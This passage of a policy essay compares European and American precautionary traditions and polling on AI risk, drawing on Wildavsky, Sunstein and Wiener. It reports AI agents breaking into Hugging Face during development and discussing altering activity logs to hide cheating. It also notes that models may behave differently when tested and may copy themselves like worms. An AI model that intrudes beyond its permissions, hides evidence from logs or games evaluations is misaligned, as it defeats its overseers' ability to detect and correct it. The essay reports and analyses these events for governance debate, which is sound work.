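Italians were as concerned as Americans, and every other European public surveyed was less concerned. The median for the nine EU countries is 35%, 15 points below the American figure. But Italy and Germany are 21 points apart, so the spread within the EU is wider than the gap between the EU median and the United States. Some of the transatlantic difference may come from the method, because Pew interviewed Europeans by phone while Americans could answer online, and some people admit more online than to an interviewer.

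Other pollsters have found a similar gap with different questions. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports an August 2025 survey in which 31% to 36% of people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia thought that AI's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, compared with 14% to 27% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Italians were less negative than Americans on this question, although Pew had found the two equally concerned a few months earlier, so a country's rank evidently depends a good deal on the wording.

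The polling company Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in nine countries whether AI was already harming society. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought so, compared with 35% across the seven continental countries, but it doesn't say when the poll was taken. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, Poland, France, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, which partly explains the lower continental figures. A serious accident could lead these undecided people to fear AI.

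A more recent survey by the British firm Public First covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. France was closer to the United States in this survey than in Pew's.

So the prediction fails for general unease, and American opinion may have moved further from it since 2025. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled toward AI after two years of warming to it. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field, 41% of Americans expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough and 27% expected it to go too far, so the absence of a federal law on frontier models does not reflect a relaxed public.

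### Why Americans might be more uneasy

These surveys cannot show why Americans are more uneasy, because the countries they compare differ in many ways. But some explanations fit the figures better than others.

In Pew's survey, Americans were much more concerned about AI than the French or Germans, even though a slightly smaller share of them had heard or read a lot about it (47%, compared with 52% in France and 51% in Germany). In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to be mainly excited about it.

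The welfare state seems a more likely explanation, particularly for worries about work. YouGov found that 33% to 36% of people in the four English-speaking countries worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 21% to 28% in the other five. But Britain, Canada and Australia have more extensive public health care than the United States and were about as worried. The English-speaking countries also did not stand out in how much people worried about their current jobs.

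Social Europe suggests that Americans are more exposed to the harms of AI. The leading companies are American, and some workers already blame AI for job losses. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said that a data center next door would be bad news, while the figures in European countries were between a third and a half of that. Greater exposure is a plausible explanation for American attitudes, but it explains less about Britain, which has no comparable AI industry and was nearly as negative in two of the surveys. A shared regulatory tradition cannot explain the similarity either, given Britain's decades in the EU.

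Familiarity could also affect attitudes to AI. 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons told Mandate they used a chatbot every week, compared with 65% of Spaniards. People may come to like AI by using it, or may avoid it because they already dislike it, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Fear of extinction and loss of control

Pew's question would count a person who is uneasy about AI because of faked videos as concerned, even if they consider extinction absurd. It might count a person who enjoys using a chatbot as excited, even if they think there is a 5% chance that its successors will kill everyone.

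YouGov asked Americans and Europeans to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Between 9% and 16% of respondents in each country picked robots or AI, while 53% to 65% picked nuclear war. YouGov's summary gives only these ranges, but the United States and any of the European countries differed by at most seven points on AI, which is small compared with the gaps on general unease.

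However, a ranking gives little information about how likely people think each cause is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% would leave AI off the list if they thought nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change were all more likely, while someone who thinks extinction from any cause is nearly impossible might still put AI in the top three.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The Argument, an American magazine, ran the poll between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Its question was more direct than YouGov's, and the two are too different for the result to show that fear had risen since YouGov's survey. The poll also doesn't show that Americans are more afraid than Europeans, because Europeans weren't asked the same question.

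Few of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only 6% of the whole sample named it, while a quarter thought extinction likely and did not name it. Some of them may have meant a distant future, and others may have given an alarming answer without much thought. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people, and those about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. A government that responds to public worry about AI may therefore be responding mostly to worry about work and children.

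Fears of losing control of AI are even harder to compare. GZERO Media reports that they were among the most common fears in Public First's survey and that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control", but it gives no figures by country. None of these results shows what share of Americans or Europeans think an AI catastrophe is likely.

Pew, YouGov, Public First and The Argument all polled before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before the extinction warnings of that September, so their results can't show how the American and European publics reacted to either.

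### Whether trust in regulators lowers fear

If people trust the authorities to control a technology, they have less reason to fear it. Strict European law would then be one reason the European public is calm.

Pew's figures are consistent with this. People in Germany and the Netherlands had the most trust in their own governments and in the EU to regulate AI, and were relatively unconcerned about it. People in Greece and Italy had the least trust and were the most concerned. Across the nine EU countries, the correlation between concern and trust in one's own country is about −0.84, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Without Greece and Italy it falls to about −0.53, so those two countries account for much of the pattern.

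Americans trust their government to regulate AI less than most of these Europeans trust theirs. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that 54% of people across 30 countries trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), the American figure was 31%, the lowest of the countries compared. Pew's figure was higher, at 44%, perhaps because it asked about regulating AI "effectively".

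The same relationship appears among individuals. In all nine EU countries, people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their government to regulate it more than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece the figures were 51% and 16%, and in Germany 78% and 56%. Pew couldn't make this comparison for Americans because it asked them about trust and concern in separate surveys. Trust also depends on who is in power. In March 2025, shortly after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI.

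But trust may not reduce the fear. In 19 countries, people who were excited about AI were more likely than those who were concerned to trust the United States to regulate it. In Brazil, 58% of the excited trusted it to do so, compared with 30% of the concerned. American regulation is unlikely to have reassured Brazilians. More likely, people who feel good about AI give favorable answers to most questions about it, including questions about regulators. Weber and Ancker cite a study of Sweden, Spain, Britain and France in which people with more trust perceived less risk, but the relationship was fairly weak.

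There is also little sign that strict law creates trust. The AI Act applies equally in Germany and Greece, yet 71% of Germans and only 38% of Greeks trusted the EU to regulate AI. Pew finished its European interviews in April 2025, before the Act's duties for the most capable models took effect, so respondents could not have been judging how well those duties worked. In the 1990s, Americans trusted their regulators more than Europeans did and worried less about GM food, even though American rules were looser.

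## Where the earlier record fails to carry over to AI

AI differs from GM crops, chemicals and nuclear power in at least six ways that could make predictions based on those technologies wrong. Some of these differences give a cautious government less reason to legislate, and others give a permissive government more reason to do so.

### A halt in one region does not stop the others

EU countries that banned the cultivation of GM crops kept them off their own fields, whatever American farmers planted. Nuclear risk is less local, since fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, but Austria removed the risk of an accident at its own reactor by never starting it. Refusing to build frontier AI gives a country much less protection. A model that escaped its developer in California could reach European computers within seconds, and an engineered virus could spread from any country.

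Suppose, for illustration, that Europe hosts 5% of frontier development, that risk is proportional to development, and that the global chance of catastrophe is 5%. A complete European halt would lower that chance by 0.25 percentage points, to 4.75%. If developers elsewhere took over half of the abandoned work, the chance would be 4.875%. If they took over all of it, the chance would remain 5%.

If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, lowering its probability by a quarter of a percentage point would mean 20 million fewer expected deaths. But Europe would have to give up all its frontier development to achieve that. An international rule that made every developer 10% less likely to cause a catastrophe would lower the probability from 5% to 4.5%, which is twice the reduction, and Europe could keep building.

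A precautionary government therefore has less reason to halt AI unilaterally than it had to ban a crop, and more reason to seek an agreement with others. The European leaders who signed the call for control in September 2026 asked for shared testing and did not offer to halt AI. We can't infer from this that they thought the risk was small.

Governments have acted alone against shared dangers before, though. The United States banned most CFC sprays in the 1970s when Europe would not, and an international treaty to limit the gases followed in 1987. But the United States was one of the largest producers of CFCs, so its ban removed a good part of the problem. It also has a large share of frontier AI. If it hosted 75% of development, an American halt would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1.25% on the same assumptions. If the tradition explanation is right, then, the country that could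 reduce the risk most by acting alone is also the least willing to do so.

### Dependence on foreign models

European companies made chemicals and reactors, and the EU adopted REACH even though its own large chemical industry had to pay for much of it. But Europe buys most of its frontier AI models from abroad, so strict rules on them fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, and few European developers have a reason to lobby against them. If regulation depends on politics, as Vogel thinks, this should make Europe stricter about AI than it was about chemicals.

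Strict rules could leave Europe without the AI models it relies on. Von der Leyen said in Dublin that 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, and 66% of those in Finland, according to The Brussels Times. If American developers withheld their best models from Europe, these businesses would lose tools that their competitors had. Von der Leyen also thinks Europe needs its own AI to protect national security, as Help Net Security reports. The Commission is planning seven "gigafactories", very large computing centers for AI, and raising about €30 billion for them. If they produce successful European developers, strict rules will burden Europe more than they do now.

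Europe's main leverage is access to its market. The AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever their developers trained them. European standards also spread abroad because companies often find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to make two versions of a product, which Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen said the EU had asked all the major AI companies what safety and security measures they had in place, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. Answering takes a company little effort, and any weakness the answers reveal probably affects the same model in other countries.

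Europe's market gives it little leverage over AI developers when meeting a demand would cost them more than the market is worth. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, $10 billion of it in Europe. It would spend $200 million on better testing to keep its European customers. But if the EU told it to stop all development for a year, and this cost it $25 billion, it would do better to leave Europe for that year. It could also keep selling older models in Europe while withholding new ones. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld from Europe a version of its Llama model that could interpret images and blamed unpredictable regulation. Europe can probably use its market to improve testing and reporting worldwide, but it is much less likely to slow the most advanced development that way.

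### Developers who warn about their own products

Seed companies said GM food was safe, and asbestos manufacturers went to court to keep selling a product that killed people. The nuclear industry came closer to admitting a danger when it refused to build reactors without a cap on its liability, but it did not tell the public that reactors might end civilization.

Leading AI developers have said almost exactly that about their products. At an industry summit in Dublin in October 2026, Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, called the recent hacking incidents "early warning shots", according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that a carton of milk was subject to more safety rules than AI, and called for new laws and mandatory incident reports.

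These warnings ought to make Europe and the United States more alike, because officials in Brussels and Washington hear them from the same people and don't need a precautionary tradition to take them seriously. The warnings also affect the burden of proof. Under the Wingspread statement, a developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% has failed to show that its product is safe. An agency could cite the same estimate as evidence of a significant risk under the Benzene ruling, although a court would want to know what the estimate was based on.

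Skeptics doubt that the warnings are worth much as evidence. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is, and large companies can afford to comply with rules that their smaller rivals can't. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025) calls the extinction risk a distraction from real dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

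There is also evidence that people warn too little. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, in which people hesitated to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. AI researchers hesitated too. People were more reluctant when they would be held responsible for the judgment. Some worried researchers may therefore stay silent. But those who join a letter with hundreds of signatures risk less than someone who speaks up alone, and each extra name adds less evidence.

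Biotechnology is a partial precedent for AI. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some genetic engineering experiments, and the next year participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. Unlike AI companies, the biologists were mostly academics with nothing to sell. The accidents they feared did not happen, the American government relaxed its rules, and by 1986 it was treating genetic engineering as an extension of older methods. Warnings from insiders can evidently have only a temporary effect on policy.

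### Danger before anything is sold

European product law mostly applies when a company wants to put something on the market. This works for a chemical, which harms nobody outside the factory while it is in a sealed drum. But an AI model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model before its release.

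The comparison with testing medicines before release, which von der Leyen relayed at the November summit, works for some kinds of misuse. Testing can reveal that a model gives instructions for making a pathogen, just as a trial can reveal that a drug damages the liver, and the developer can then fix the problem before releasing the model.

Testing works less well for loss of control, because the test itself can be dangerous. Unlike a drug, an AI agent can act outside the laboratory by itself, on any computer it can reach. A capable model may also recognize a test and behave differently in it, which a drug cannot do. The Journal's *This week's snazzy AI event in the RDS* raises the related problem that AI is less predictable than the cars and kettles that inspectors usually test.

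But drug regulation covers more than the stage von der Leyen mentioned. In both Europe and the United States, a company needs permission before it gives an experimental drug to people. It usually tests the drug on animals first, then on a few dozen volunteers, and later on hundreds or thousands of patients. For AI, the equivalent would be permission to train a much larger model or connect it to the internet, with wider access after each successful stage. Neither the AI Act nor any American law requires this.

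Europe's long experience of approving products gives it less of an advantage with AI, even if its law is stricter on paper. California requires developers to report on the risks of using their AI models internally, a stage that the AI Act mostly leaves out.

Europe and the United States both regulate dangerous activities as well as products. They license reactors before companies build them, and since 1990 EU law has required laboratories to contain GM microorganisms. Hassabis wants AI companies to bring in containment experts from biology and nuclear power, and he suggested testing new models offline first. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued the same week that developers should assume a model is compromised and restrict what it can do from the start. Nuclear licensing and biological containment are useful precedents, but the contrast between a cautious Europe and a permissive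 United States is much weaker in those fields than it is for GM food.

### When speed looks like the cautious choice

In a race to build AI, each side can argue that speed reduces the danger from the technology itself, because a less careful rival will otherwise build it first. American officials who treat AI as a security matter make this argument about China. Europeans talk about a race too. According to Yeni Şafak's *European leaders gather for informal meeting on AI, Ukraine*, European Parliament president Roberta Metsola said in Dublin that she hated the "mantra" that Europe had lost it. Supporters of GM crops did not argue that planting them faster would make them safer. The Reagan administration wanted to lead in biotechnology for economic reasons, and France built reactors quickly to secure its energy supply.

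This reasoning can make sense to each side and still leave both worse off. Suppose that two powers are developing advanced AI and that the first system finished determines whether there is a catastrophe. Each believes that it is the careful one. It puts the risk from its own system at 2% if it takes its time and 4% if it hurries, and the risk from its rival's system at 10% and 12%. At equal speed, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, it wins 80% of the time. Each side would then estimate the chance of catastrophe as follows:

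| | Rival takes its time | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **We take our time** | 6% | 10% |
| **We hurry** | 5.2% | 8% |

If the rival takes its time, hurrying lowers the estimate from 6% to 5.2%, because 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%. If the rival hurries, hurrying lowers it from 10% to 8%. Each power can therefore justify hurrying as a precaution. Both do so and end up at 8%, although they could have stayed at 6% by agreeing to take their time.

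The result depends on each side's belief that it is much more careful than the other. If both systems carried a 6% risk when unhurried and 8% when hurried, one side hurrying alone would raise the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 7.6%, and neither side could justify hurrying on grounds of safety. Equal risk is the more plausible assumption for loss of control, because it matters little who built a system that nobody can control, but who built it matters a good deal if the danger is deliberate misuse by a government.

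Virkkunen said at the October summit that global competition was so intense that AI companies did not seem to be putting enough time and resources into testing their models. If she is right, a government with a precautionary tradition could make AI more dangerous by joining that competition, even while believing that it was reducing the risk.

### Learning from mistakes

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the permissive tradition its best-known defense. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote four days after the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky (1979) argued that people learn by making mistakes and correcting them, and that nobody can do anything new if every attempt needs a guarantee against error. The first version of a technology is rarely reliable, and it improves because people use it. He also thought that a society that spends its wealth on preventing every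 imaginable harm will have little left when something unimagined happens. He called prevention "anticipation" and the ability to recover "resilience", and wanted more resilience.

Wildavsky developed the argument in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of this and other books, Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. The earlier technologies mostly suit his approach. Three Mile Island led to better safety requirements, and even after Chernobyl, the rest of the world could still learn from the accident.

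AI is neither well understood nor predictable, so Wildavsky's test favors resilience. But resilience requires somebody to survive the mistake. Under his "rule of sacrifice", a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. If one airline goes bankrupt, the others can learn from its errors, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Wildavsky also recognized that backups protect a system only if they fail independently. Copies of one AI model have the same flaws, so thousands of them could fail together.

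How much people can learn from failures depends on how many they survive. If one serious AI failure in ten were unrecoverable, and learning did not change those odds, people would have an average of nine recoverable failures to learn from before an unrecoverable one. If half were unrecoverable, they would have an average of one. Even in the first case, there is a 10% chance that the first serious failure would be unrecoverable, leaving people no earlier one to learn from.

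People also have to notice a mistake to learn from it. According to Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had discussed altering activity logs to hide that they had cheated. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks there is a reasonable chance that a similar failure will lead to an irreversible loss of human control. Anthropic has warned that small AI models may be only months away from copying themselves between devices like computer worms, with no central switch to turn them off.

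The main reply is that mistakes with AI will remain recoverable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies. The record so far fits this view. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and developers and governments paid more attention to containment afterwards. But we would also expect a run of recoverable failures before an unrecoverable one, so we can't tell from the record which view is right.

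Wildavsky was less extreme than some of his followers. In the 1979 letter he accepted precautions against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. His preference for resilience is still useful for disasters that people would survive. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that AI governance concentrates on prevention and neglects what to do when prevention fails. A permissive government could therefore follow most of Wildavsky's advice and still take precautions against an AI catastrophe.

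### Sunstein's objection and his narrower rule

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. His reason is that in the relevant cases every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so regulators who took the principle literally would have to reject them all. Banning a powerful AI system might prevent a loss of control, but it might also delay a medical treatment that would have saved lives.

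On his account, people believe the principle guides them because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, assume nature is benign, and fear the risks that come easily to mind. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be, neglect how likely it is, and overlook the side effects of regulation.

Sunstein's objection works against the version of precaution that makes developers prove safety, but not against the milder version in the Rio Declaration. It also loses some force when one risk is far larger than the others, because regulators can then choose the option that avoids it. Sunstein later proposed special rules for such cases in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), which suggests that if a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, this could mean building ways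 to shut down large computing centers before anyone knows whether a shutdown will be necessary.

Sunstein's second rule calls for precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for the rule. The first is that people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic outcome adds to the expected loss. The second is that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. The third is the difference between risk, where people can estimate probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can't.

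In *'We simply do not know'*, Sunstein applies this distinction to AI. Regulators who know only a range of probabilities may still know enough to decide. In the earlier example, a gain of 100 against a loss of 5,000 breaks even at about a 2% chance of failure. A cost-benefit regulator should refuse permission if the chance lies somewhere between 3% and 10%, and grant it if the chance lies between 0.1% and 1%. A range of 1% to 5% doesn't settle the matter, because it includes the break-even point.

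When even a range of probabilities is unavailable, regulators could follow the "maximin" rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks this makes most sense if one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and if caution doesn't sacrifice a great deal. AI clearly meets the first condition but perhaps not the second, since he expects extraordinary gains from it in wealth, health and safety. He adds that a society that spent money to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe could have none left to prevent more likely harms. He also finds earlier writers' examples for maximin, GM crops and nuclear power, "badly out of date". Even so, he concludes that strong protective measures against AI are reasonable if the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

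*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws the firmer conclusion that Sunstein's reasoning would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Tokson (2024) likewise argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that American policymakers should act on AI risks they can't quantify. So an American argument based on cost-benefit analysis can lead to something close to European precaution when the possible loss is large enough. If the two legal philosophies recommend similar policies on catastrophic AI risk, they can't explain much of the difference between European and American policy on it. Officials' estimates of the danger and of the drawbacks of caution probably explain more.

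### Neglect of disasters that have never happened

Both governments may also be reacting too little. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that people mismanage rare catastrophes because they have no experience of them. He identifies three causes:

- **The unavailability heuristic.** People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an AI catastrophe.
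- **Mass numbing.** Concern does not rise in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths do not seem a thousand times worse than a million.
- **Underdeterrence.** The threat of punishment does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible or destroy the courts.

The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, but Wiener expects experts to worry more about rare catastrophes. He also thinks the best argument for acting early against such catastrophes is that people can't learn from experience, which he considers a stronger reason than uncertainty about the danger. This answers Wildavsky directly, because it makes precaution depend on whether trial and error is possible.

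The earlier record is consistent with Wiener's argument. Britain became strict about beef after people died of mad cow disease, Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, and the United States tightened airport security after September 11. If both sides need a disaster before they take strong precautions, Europe's stricter record on food and chemicals is weak evidence of whether it will act in time on AI.

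Opinion polls only partly fit his account. The American voters who told The Argument that extinction from AI was likely could evidently imagine it, but few made it a top issue, so they seem to give the danger low political priority more than they overlook it. The widespread fear of nuclear war is also hard to explain on his account, since no large-scale nuclear war has happened. Hiroshima and decades of films may have made such a war easy to imagine, and films about AI could have a similar effect.

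Wiener does not conclude that every precaution is better than none, because a measure against one catastrophe can make another more likely. For example, a long halt to AI research might leave the world less able to stop a pandemic.

### What does carry over

Governments still respond to new dangers with the agencies they already have. The European Commission has long regulated product safety, while the United States has intelligence agencies that can test models for hacking skills and state attorneys general who are used to suing companies. This should lead Europe to focus on what companies sell, and the United States on security threats and harm that has already happened, even if their officials hold the same views about catastrophe.

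Burdens of proof carry over to AI too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a ruling by the EU's General Court that precaution gives public health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests. A European regulator could use that reasoning to defend a restriction on AI. An American agency would still need evidence of a significant risk under a statute like OSHA's. The agency would also find it harder to extend an old law to AI, because the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

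Habits of enforcement may matter as much as the rules. In Europe, companies registered thousands of chemicals under REACH with incomplete data. European and American law both prohibited software that cheats on emissions tests, but American regulators, not European ones, got Volkswagen to admit in 2015 that it had used such software. The company agreed the next year to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle claims in the United States. If these habits persist, an AI developer that hid a dangerous flaw might break a stricter law in Europe but pay more for it in America. That prospect could deter ordinary negligence but would do much less to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe.
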